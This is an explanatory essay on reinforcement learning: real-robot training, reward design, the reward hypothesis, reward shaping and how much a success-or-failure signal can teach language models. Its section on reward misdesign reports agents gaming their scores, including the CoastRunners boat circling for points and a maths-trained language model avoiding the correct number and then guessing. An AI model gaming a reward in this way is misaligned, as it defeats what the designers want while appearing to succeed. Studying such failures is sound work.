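### Robots that learn on real hardware

A physical machine can't play ten years of games in 12 hours. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that moves a real joystick while a camera films the screen. The system costs under $1,000 and ran for weeks without a mechanical failure, and agents learned directly on it. Small differences between the conditions during learning and later use made them play significantly worse. The emulator still supplied the game and the reward, so losing a game didn't damage anything.

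Robot arms that handle objects lose that protection. In *Q-OIL* (2026), an arm must pick up a pen and drop it into a bowl. It gets a reward of 1 when a trained classifier detects the pen in the bowl. Each attempt lasts at most 200 steps and starts with the pen in a new random position within a limited area. If the arm fumbles, it can often grasp the pen again and finish within the same attempt.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a slightly richer score of 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step. Without discounting, 200 such steps cancel the 10 points for success, so finishing sooner earns a higher score.

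In both projects, a person watches the robot and takes over the controls when it needs help. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), a mobile robot learns from a success-or-failure reward, and human control accounts for roughly 15–20% of its steps early in training and 0–3% near the end. The corrections show the robot good actions and presumably also produce successes early on, when its own policy would rarely succeed. Self-play serves a similar purpose for AlphaZero, but it isn't available to a robot using a pen, which has no opponent.

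Researchers are trying to reduce the human attention that robot learning requires. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested five tasks on a real arm, including folding a towel and inserting a memory module, and reports 57% fewer human interventions than an earlier method, with average success 8.6% higher. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) points out that each mistake on a robot hand with many joints uses up robot time, resets and attention to the hardware. Its method trains a model to predict when a person would take over, and the robot treats a high probability as a warning.

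Engineers can move much of the practice into a simulator, as they did with the humanoid that learned to walk by evolution strategies. The learner then depends on the physics the engineers wrote. The robot-hand researchers accept that an accurate simulator reduces the practice needed on the real machine, but a new hand or task still requires some.

### What came with the score

The table lists what each system had besides a designed score (the "value function"), which people sometimes describe as all it learned from.

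| System | Score | Practice | Reset | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, raw-board version | The winner and size of the win, at the end | 200,000 games | A new starting board | The legal moves and the positions they lead to |
| AlphaZero, chess | +1, 0 or −1 at the end | 44 million games | A new starting board | The exact rules, for play and for search |
| MuZero, Atari | Changes in the game's points | 20 billion frames per game | The emulator restarts the game | A working copy of the game |
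| *Q-OIL* arm, pen task | 1 when the pen is in the bowl | Attempts of up to 200 steps | The pen gets a new random position | A trained success detector and human corrections |

The description is fair in one respect, since nobody supplied the right actions in the first three rows. MuZero on Atari comes closest to learning from a score alone, but it also had an emulator that could produce billions of frames on demand. A score only rates outcomes, and something else has to generate them. AlphaZero used the rules of the game to generate outcomes both in its practice games and inside its search. MuZero used them only for practice.

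### Conditions for success

The most basic condition is a score that is easy to compute and matches what people want. In chess, checking who has won takes almost no computation, and winning is the whole aim. The pen task is harder to score because it needs a classifier, which can be wrong. Writing a good history essay has no such score. A program can count the words and check the dates, but judging the explanation takes a knowledgeable reader, and nobody wants an essay that merely maximises what the program can check.

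The learner must also be able to generate many trials quickly. A robot that took one minute per attempt would need 84 years to match AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. Matching TD-Gammon's 200,000 games would take it about four and a half months, which is at least conceivable. Tesauro recognized this limit in 1995 and gave financial trading as an example, since the learner may have only a fixed set of historical data and no way to generate more.

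The solved problems could also be reset between attempts. A lost game has no lasting effect once the pieces are back in place, and a dropped pen usually stays within reach. In surgery on living patients, by contrast, a trainee who cuts an artery can't return the patient to the start of the operation. Even harmless tasks can be awkward to reset. *Q-OIL* also has a robot unbutton a shirt, and someone or something must button it again before the next attempt.

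Finally, the starting behaviour has to succeed now and then. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that explores at random does not meet this condition. In a cliff corridor of thirty squares, a random agent would reach the end about once in a billion attempts. Self-play, demonstrations and human corrections all raise the early success rate. For language models such as DeepSeek-R1, training on text raises it before the model receives any score.

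A list of conditions drawn only from successes proves little, since failed projects may have met the same conditions and gone unpublished. MuZero's Atari results are better evidence that an agent needs to succeed early. The algorithm, the emulator and the training length of 20 billion frames were the same for every game, and every game was easy to score and reset, yet MuZero scored no points in the two games with such remote rewards. There is no comparison as well controlled for the other conditions.

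These conditions can also partly make up for one another. Agent57 reached rare rewards through better exploration and decades' worth of simulated play. The robot arms can learn despite expensive trials because a person supplies early successes and prevents some of the failures. A person can only give this help on tasks that people already know how to do.

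## What a single score can express, and how designs go wrong

A single number can express success at chess or at dropping a pen into a bowl. But a taxi passenger wants to arrive safely, quickly and cheaply, so somebody has to combine those wishes into a single score before a self-driving taxi can learn from it.

Sutton's reward hypothesis, as quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be expressed as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The scalar signal is the reward, a single number, and the expected value is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

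The hypothesis is about whether a suitable score exists, not whether a designer can find it. Even if some score captured exactly what passengers want from a taxi, every taxi company might still write down some other score.

### The price of a crash

Suppose a designer gives the taxi +1 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −c for a crash. If the taxi crashes with probability p whenever it sets out, the expected score of driving is

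(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−c) = 1 − p(1 + c)

Parking scores 0, so the learner prefers driving whenever p is below 1/(1 + c).

| Penalty for a crash, c | The learner drives if the chance of a crash is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |
| 999,999 | one in a million |

An agent will accept almost one crash in every eleven trips if the crash penalty is ten times the reward, even though that penalty may look severe. Few designers would agree to that rate if asked directly. It is safer to choose the highest tolerable crash probability, q, and then set the ratio of penalty to reward, c, to 1/q − 1.

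A success-or-failure signal can't describe this task because it has only two values for three outcomes, so two outcomes must share a value. If success means completing the trip, parking and crashing both score 0, and the learner will set out whenever it has some chance of arriving, however likely a crash is. If success means avoiding a crash, a parked taxi scores as well as one that arrives, and the learner has no reason to leave the garage.

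### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full record of what an agent observed and did. The preferences also cover lotteries, in which histories occur with given probabilities. They prove that, on this interpretation, a reward of the usual kind can represent a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

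*Completeness* means that, for any two histories or lotteries, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent. Being indifferent is different from being unable to compare them. Someone who is indifferent between two routes will take whichever is a dollar cheaper, but someone who can't compare a walk on the beach with eating breakfast may still be unable to choose if the coffee improves. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) uses the walk and the breakfast as an example of values that may have no common scale. A designer who writes a reward covering both has to put them on one scale anyway.

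*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. Bowling and colleagues think no coherent goal has them, which is reasonable for one person, but a taxi may have several passengers. Suppose the first passenger prefers the coast road, then the inland road, then the motorway. The second ranks them inland, motorway, coast, and the third motorway, coast, inland. By two votes to one, they prefer the coast road to the inland road, the inland road to the motorway, and the motorway to the coast road. No three numbers can be ordered that way, so there may be no score for a taxi that takes its goal from majority votes.

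*Independence* means that mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't change which is better. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate. A limit on risk can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest trips it can get while keeping the daily chance of a crash at or below 1%. The slow road has a risk of 1% and the fast road 1.5%, so the company prefers the slow road. If it instead tosses a coin each morning and leaves the taxi in the garage on heads, the risks fall to 0.5% and 0.75%. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers the fast road. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for goals that maximise one sum of rewards while keeping another above a threshold.

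People also violate independence with no limit in mind. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble that pays one million with probability 89%, five million with probability 10% and nothing with probability 1%. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of one million too. Bowling and colleagues respond to findings about human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from how they pursue them. That response works if the choice was a mistake, but it is less convincing for someone who understands the arithmetic and still wants the certain million.

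*Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is arriving, B is parking and C is crashing, c determines the odds at which the gamble is as good as parking. A designer who rejects any chance of a crash, however small, violates continuity because no such odds exist.

These four conditions are enough to give every history a number, its utility u, such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in u that the step causes. But to compute this reward, the agent or an observer might need to remember the whole history, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step.

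The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, makes a Markov reward possible. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The difference in their utilities must become

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. An earlier step can therefore shrink a later preference but can't reverse it. A driver who likes to return by a different road breaks this condition. After going out along the coast she prefers to come back inland, and after going out inland she prefers the coast.

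When all five conditions hold, utility takes the form u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). This is the ordinary return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for building the reward from the preferences. Their theorem is exact, but it does not show how many of the goals people care about satisfy the conditions.

### Goals that depend on what came before

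Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already worked out what happens when preferences are not additive. They start with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and add memorylessness, which means that the past never changes which future is better. They show that each step then needs two numbers, a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) that applies to everything afterwards:

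u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

Suppose a taxi can pay 15 to join a promotion that doubles its fares for the rest of the day, and each fare is normally 10. With one fare left, joining gives −15 + 2 × 10 = 5, which is less than the 10 it would earn without joining. With two fares left, joining gives −15 + 2 × 20 = 25, which is more than the 20 it would earn otherwise. A plain sum of rewards can't reproduce this if the situation the agent sees doesn't include the promotion. Joining would add the same amount to the total whatever came later, so it would either always be worthwhile or never be.

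Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, called additivity, to get plain sums. It makes every multiplier equal to 1. A still stronger condition applies when only the start and the end matter, as in chess or freestyle swimming. Utility is then the difference between a number for the final state and a number for the initial state. Gymnastics and diving don't meet this condition because the judges score how the athlete moves.

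Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, begin from tasks instead of preferences over lotteries. They describe three ways a designer might specify one:

- a set of acceptable policies, each of which must score higher than every other policy
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of histories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a halfway point within twenty".

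For each kind, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. In one example, an agent has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. The driver who comes home by a different road has the same task. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for going out by the coast and inland roads, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards for coming back by them. Her two acceptable trips score x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the two unacceptable ones score x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Added together, the acceptable scores are

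(x₁ + y₂) + (x₂ + y₁) = (x₁ + y₁) + (x₂ + y₂)

which is also the total for the unacceptable ones. If each acceptable trip scored more than each unacceptable one, the left side would be larger than the right. The designer therefore can't find suitable numbers, however long the search. Discounting doesn't help, because it only rescales y₁ and y₂.

This failure is easy to repair. If the agent's state on the way home includes the road it took on the way out, the reward can be 1 for a different road and 0 for the same one. The result is less damaging to the reward hypothesis than it first looks, although the repair only works if somebody notices what the state is missing. The same problem arises in a grid world where the agent may walk in any direction but must never change direction, and adding the agent's previous direction to the state fixes it.

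Abel and colleagues also found such cases among randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies. They used small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also found an efficient algorithm that either produces a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They tested it on a small grid with a goal square, a fire square and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent moved at right angles to the direction it needed to go and relied on a slip to carry it forward. An agent trained on the computed reward quickly learned one of these policies, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly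 different behaviour.

The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment and a list of good policies. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention that a designer who knows the best action in every state can simply give +1 for that action and −1 for any other. Both methods show that a reward exists, but anyone who has the information they require could teach the agent by supervised learning.

### One number or several

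*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving the agent several scores and keeping them separate. It responds to David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, who had argued earlier that year that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence. Silver and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism, writing that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

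A weighted sum of objectives can miss good compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, one of the first two policies always gets at least 5, while the third gets 4. A learner that maximises the weighted sum will therefore never choose the compromise, even if every passenger would prefer it. The designer could instead score each trip by the lower of its two ratings, which gives 0, 0 and 4. This score is still a single number, so the example shows a problem with weighted sums, not with single scores in general.

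The goal "never trade safety for speed" is a harder test. Suppose a slow trip scores 1, a fast trip 1 + b and a crash −c, and driving fast adds a probability q of crashing. The learner prefers to drive fast whenever

q < b / (1 + b + c)

With b = 0.1 and c = 10, the learner accepts an extra risk of up to 0.9%. With c = 1,000,000, it accepts about one in ten million. The limit gets smaller as c grows but never reaches zero. Setting b to 0 stops the learner from trading safety for speed, but then it no longer prefers the faster of two equally safe trips. Adding an aversion to risk, for example by squaring the crash penalty, would only produce another finite number with its own limit.

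Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right that it takes two numbers, not one, to represent this goal exactly. The agent compares the chances of a crash first and considers speed only if those chances are equal. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary.

However, a taxi that followed this rule would never leave the garage, since every trip adds some risk. If it had to drive, it would accept any delay for the smallest gain in safety. People who say they never trade safety for speed probably don't mean this. They may mean that safety should get far more weight than speed, which one number can represent. Or they may mean that the taxi should go as fast as it can while keeping risk below a limit. Such a limit violates independence, as in the coin-tossing company example, and requires a second number or an explicit constraint.

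In a known environment with a short list of policies, a single score can sometimes give the same ranking as the strict rule. If the crash probabilities of any two policies are either equal or at least 0.001 apart, and speed is worth at most 0.1, a crash penalty of 100 is large enough to always rank the safer policy first. On a new road where the gap is 0.0001, the same penalty is too small to guarantee this. Abel and colleagues prove the related result that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

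Keeping several separate scores also has practical advantages. Vamplew and colleagues note that an agent can learn about each objective separately and adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas an agent trained only on the combined total may have to learn again. Engineers who investigate an accident can also see which trade-off led to it. But a taxi at a junction can only go one way, so some rule still has to turn the separate scores into a choice. Vamplew and colleagues would let people choose a trade-off after seeing what each one leads to, which is easier than choosing weights in advance.

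### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

Even when a good score exists, designers often write a different one. The best-known case is the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

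In an older example, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to reach a destination. They rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, earning a reward during the half of each circle that took it closer.

Language models have made it cheap to test many rewards. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had one language model write 50 candidate rewards for training a smaller one on school mathematics problems. They added each candidate to three fixed rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, trained the model with GRPO for 500 steps, and tested it on 1,319 questions. The table gives the accuracy with no added reward and with four of the candidates:

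| Reward added to the three fixed ones | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| +5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and less for longer reasoning | 3.0% |
| −1 if the correct answer appears in the reasoning, +1 otherwise | 5.5% |
| +3 for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, −1 otherwise | 9.4% |
| Up to +3 for reasoning with three or more lines | 64.9% |

The penalty for writing the answer in the reasoning was meant to prevent copying, but the model learned to avoid the correct number while reasoning and then guess. The length limit cut off its reasoning on harder problems.

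The failure with the bonus for short correct reasoning is more puzzling because this score, unlike the boat's, ranked the behaviour the designer wanted highest. Ahmadi and colleagues think the model learned to be brief before it learned to solve the problems, so it wrote almost no reasoning and then an arbitrary number. This explanation is incomplete, since by their own description a wrong answer earned none of the bonus. The collapse also occurred when they trained on five randomly drawn rewards that included this one, with accuracy falling to 2.4%.

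The most successful candidate in the table looks the easiest to exploit, since a model could fill three lines with nonsense. Ahmadi and colleagues checked for this and found that correct answers came with more lines and more arithmetic than incorrect ones, which is evidence against simple padding. Their accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, though, because they ranked the candidates and reported the results on the same test questions. Neither the failures nor this success would have been easy to predict from reading the rewards.

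### Scores for driving

A driving company can't train 50 taxis on real roads to see which score works, so *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) looks for ways to catch bad scores before training. It lists what a score for driving might have to include: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone else. The people affected disagree about how much each of these matters. The researchers found no established method for measuring how well a score fits those people's interests.

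Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 rewarded particular ways of driving in addition to good results. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or steering straight, and penalised them for changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues recommend scoring outcomes and letting the agent learn how to achieve them.

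They offer eight checks for a proposed score. One is to find two trips that people agree on how to rank and see whether the score ranks them the same way. Another uses break-even points like those in the crash table to compare the level of risk implied by the score with a level that people accept. Most, and often all, of the published scores failed the tests for the first three checks.

A reward for good habits can also raise the crash risk that the learner accepts without anyone noticing. Suppose the designer with c = 10 adds 0.1 for every second that the taxi spends near the centre of its lane. A ten-minute trip now earns up to 60 extra points, for a total of 61. If crashes happen at the start of a trip, before the taxi has earned anything, the learner will drive whenever the risk is below 61/71, or 86%, compared with 9% before the bonus, even though the crash penalty is unchanged.

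*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same difficulty in combining conflicting objectives and adds that driving depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the unit of reward. This would at least make the relative weights of the objectives visible, since an engineer who has to enter the cost of a collision in dollars can compare that figure with other estimates.

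### Hints that cancel out

Designers add rewards for good habits because the true score often arrives too late to learn from easily. Researchers call these additions reward shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add them without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a rough guess at how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

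F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the extra rewards from an episode are added together with the usual discounting, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain. For an episode of T steps, the total is

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If every state that ends an episode has a potential of 0, the total shaping reward is −Φ(first state), whatever the agent did along the way. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so their ranking stays the same.

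The cliff corridor shows the cancellation. Give its four squares potentials of 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and give 0 to both the far end and the bottom of the cliff. There is no discount. Each step from one square to the next adds 1/4, and leaving the corridor in either direction takes back everything the agent has collected:

| Attempt | Extra rewards | Total extra | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
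| Falls from square 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls from square 2 | 1/4 − 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls from square 3 | 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls from square 4 | 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 − 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the end | 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 − 3/4 | 0 | 1 |

The totals are the same as with the success-or-failure signal, but the agent gets useful information much sooner. It receives 1/4 for its first step forward, and −1/2 immediately if it steps off the third square. With the success-or-failure signal, its first fall from that square would look no different from any other move.

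The earlier scheme gives a quarter-point for every forward step and never deducts points. In the original corridor this does no harm, because the agent can only go forward or fall. If it could also step backwards, it could pace between the first two squares and earn 1/4 each time it went forward. Five rounds would earn 1¼, more than the 1 it gets for crossing. The same flaw led the bicycle to ride in circles. With potentials, the agent loses the 1/4 it earned for a forward step when it steps back, so pacing earns nothing.

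DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's targets as shaping rewards that changed the best policy because they were not based on potentials. But potential-based shaping needs a sound score to start from, and in OpenAI's account the researchers had no separate score for finishing the race, because the game itself awarded points through the targets.

A poor choice of potentials can still slow learning, because the guarantee covers only which policies are best, not how soon the agent finds one. The method also preserves any fault in the original score. Adding potentials to the reward of a taxi with c = 10 might help it learn faster, but it would still learn to drive rather than park when the chance of a crash was 8%.

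## How much a success-or-failure signal can teach

Potential-based hints help only if the designer can guess which situations are promising. A success-or-failure signal requires only that the designer can recognise success. Researchers have doubted since the 1950s that a learner could learn much from so little information.

### Newell's doubt

Allen Newell, who worked on some of the first chess and theorem-proving programs, thought it "extremely doubtful whether there is enough information in 'win, lose or draw'" for a chess program to learn anything in the time available. He thought each game would have to yield much more information, and proposed breaking play into subgoals that succeed or fail separately.

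Winning a game of chess may involve a million internal decisions, and the result doesn't show which of them deserve credit. Marvin Minsky (1961) quoted Newell on this problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* and agreed with him completely. Dividing the credit equally among the decisions works only if they hardly affect one another, and Minsky thought that machines built that way would be weak at solving problems.

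Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg that tried to write other programs. It put together 64 random instructions, ran them on a small task such as computing the AND of two bits, and after a success made those instructions more likely to appear again. It solved some extremely simple tasks, but took about 1,000 times as long as blind chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment. An instruction is useful only as part of a group that does something together, so a rule that rewards instructions one at a time favours the wrong ones, and learning from success this way can be worse than having no success signal.

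Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, already got more out of each game. It learned to play better than Samuel in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without their weights. According to Minsky, the program learned without waiting for the result of the game. It compared its rating of a position with the rating it got by looking further ahead, and used the difference as a correction, much as temporal-difference learning does.

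TD-Gammon and AlphaZero later learned from game results alone, so this is possible, despite Newell's doubt. But he was writing about "available time scales", and no machine of the 1950s could have played AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. He was also right that a program needs more than one correction per game. Both later programs calculated the extra corrections themselves from their own predictions, and AlphaZero also used search.

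### Bits per attempt

Information theory can make Newell's worry precise. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, then learning whether it succeeded gives, on average, at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. A teacher who reveals the correct answer gives −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the learner had put on that answer.

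| Chance of success, p | Bits from success or failure | Bits from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

As the learner gets worse, it gets more information from the correct answer and less from the score. When its probability of success is p = 0.01, a success provides 6.6 bits, the same as the correct answer, but happens on average once in a hundred attempts. The other ninety-nine attempts fail, and each failure provides only about 0.015 bits because it was already likely.

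Above p = 0.5, the score gives more information than the correct answer does. At p = 0.9, the score gives 0.47 bits and the correct answer gives 0.15. A success-or-failure signal is therefore quite informative for a learner that is already competent, and for one that plays against itself and wins half its games.

### A longer corridor

In the cliff corridor, a random policy succeeds on average once in 2ⁿ attempts, where n is the number of squares. That is once in 16 attempts for four squares and about once in a million for twenty. Counting bits leads to the same estimate for twenty squares. Identifying the one correct sequence of moves takes 20 bits, and each attempt provides about 0.00002 bits when the chance of success is one in a million, so the learner needs roughly a million attempts.

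This calculation assumes that the learner sees only its final score. Suppose it also sees which square it is on, keeps a separate value for each action on each square, and starts every value at an optimistic guess of 0.5. It always picks the action with the higher value, or picks at random when the values are equal. The first time it steps off the corridor from a particular square, it scores 0, and the value of stepping off there drops below 0.5. The value of moving forward is still 0.5, because it leads to another square with a value of 0.5. The learner therefore never steps off from the same square twice, and it reaches the end of the corridor after at most twenty falls.

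The score is the same 0 or 1 in both cases. The million attempts shrink to about twenty because the learner also uses what it observes, and a record of where it fell gives it much more information than the score does. So the learner needs exponentially many attempts when success is rare and it ignores everything but the score. But the faster method depends on returning to the same few squares. In backgammon or a long piece of writing, situations rarely repeat exactly, and trying every action once in each of them would take too long.

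### Counting bits in language models

Language models have revived Newell's doubt. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of existing text and receives a correction for every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens before a checker marks the answer right or wrong. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimated the difference.

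Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. But text is fairly predictable, so a model already trained on a lot of it gains only about 3 bits from each new token. Ord checks this against rough figures for GPT-4, whose trillion or so parameters could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits. It trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

For reinforcement learning, Ord uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose first version wrote about 12,000 tokens per competition problem and a later version 23,000. Each attempt provides at most one bit, which works out to less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, or a thirty-thousandth of the pretraining figure. For agents that work through long software tasks, he guesses a million tokens per attempt.

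A success-or-failure signal gives a full bit of information only when success and failure are equally likely, so it gives less when the problems are hard. A model that picks at random from 100,000 tokens has a success rate of 0.00001. It needs four tenfold improvements to reach 0.1. If each takes about the same amount of computing, the signal provides almost no information for most of that time.

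Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. He adds that partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. Bits also differ in value, since success or failure always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely matters. He guesses that the shortage of information will limit breadth, with models improving at the tasks they train on and little else.

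Reinforcement learning often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred updates, which is hard to explain by counting bits alone. One explanation starts from Ord's last caution. Pretraining supplies many more bits, but most of them concern the wording of particular texts and are mostly noise for a model that needs to solve equations. The bit at the end of an attempt is about what the designer wants, so a few of them can move the model a short distance in the right direction.

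On this view, the shortage of bits matters only when the model has a lot left to learn. A pretrained model has already learned language and many ways of solving problems, and it may need only a small adjustment to favour the better ones. An Atari program that starts with random parameters has to learn everything from the score, including how to make sense of the screen, which would explain why it needs decades of simulated play. This view would also explain why developers first train language models on examples similar to the target tasks. The examples raise the success rate and leave the model less to learn from the score.

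The reply also offers a more speculative explanation of why older programs could learn from stored attempts made by earlier policies, while language models often get worse when their attempts are even slightly out of date. In this explanation, old attempts introduce bias but reduce noise. The reduction in noise outweighs the bias for a program that gets very few bits of information, but a pretrained model is already so finely adjusted that even a small bias does more harm than the reduced noise does good.

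The reply also points out that training a model to imitate its own successful answers, which corrects it at every token, tends to work less well than a policy gradient. But the model generated those tokens itself, so they contain no new information for it. The only new information is which answers passed, and the policy gradient uses that too. If one method works better, the cause must be something other than the number of bits, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

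The reply is right about the main point, but how far it applies depends on how much the model must learn. Suppose a model already knows a good method for some kind of problem but uses it one time in a hundred. Getting it to use that method every time takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. At 0.08 bits per attempt, about 80 attempts could supply them. Now suppose the model must learn 10,000 foreign words, at 10 bits each. At the same rate, that would take over a million attempts, so it would be better to train the model on a dictionary.

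Counting bits also leaves out the computation a learner does. AlphaZero's 44 million chess results contain at most 70 million bits, or about 9 megabytes, even if wins, draws and losses were equally common. A player with unlimited computing power would learn nothing about chess from those games, because the rules already determine the best move in every position. AlphaZero needed to play because it couldn't work out the best moves directly from the rules. The number of bits received is therefore a good guide to how far a score alone can take a learner that starts with nothing, but it doesn't reliably predict how much a capable learner will improve.

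### Training against thinking time

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord makes a separate argument that reinforcement learning gives poor returns, based on how performance rises with computing power. He compares two charts that OpenAI published of the accuracy of o1, its first reasoning model, on a mathematics competition. In one, OpenAI gave the model more reinforcement learning, and in the other it let the finished model write longer answers. Using about a hundred times more computing power per answer raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

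The training line is half as steep, so matching the rise from 20% to 80% would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much training. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 seems consistent with this, as accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord argues that companies could afford such increases only because they started from a tiny base. By his estimate, a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times as much reinforcement learning. The abstract of the preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), gives the same ratio. Oxford's repository lists the preprint as not peer reviewed.

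Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are too limited to support such a firm figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and Ord read the slopes off a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites one study in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, but at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost.

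Epoch AI also objects that long answers don't stay expensive. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, a different OpenAI model reached the same score with 5 million. The cost fell roughly threefold in those eight months, and Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall five to tenfold a year. This is a good objection to Ord's worry about running costs, but it has little bearing on how much a model learns from a score. On that question, Epoch AI partly agrees with Ord. It accepts that using more computing per answer is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks the model can already do, but adds that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that no amount of extra thinking would have solved.

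The shortage of bits doesn't predict the poor scaling, although Ord says the two are consistent. If training brought a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing, it would need 10,000 times as much computing to reach any given level of performance. On a graph with a logarithmic axis for computing, that moves the whole line sideways without making it flatter. Something else would have to flatten it, such as answers getting longer as training goes on, or the model running out of problems it sometimes fails. The 10,000-fold figure is a rough estimate from OpenAI's models up to 2025, and it doesn't establish how much a success-or-failure signal can teach.

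### Learned values and easier starts

The claim that success and failure are enough could mean that the designer need not supply any other score. It could also mean that the learner needs no other information, but the corridor example showed how inefficient learning would then be. Remedies for rare success differ in how much the designer must contribute.

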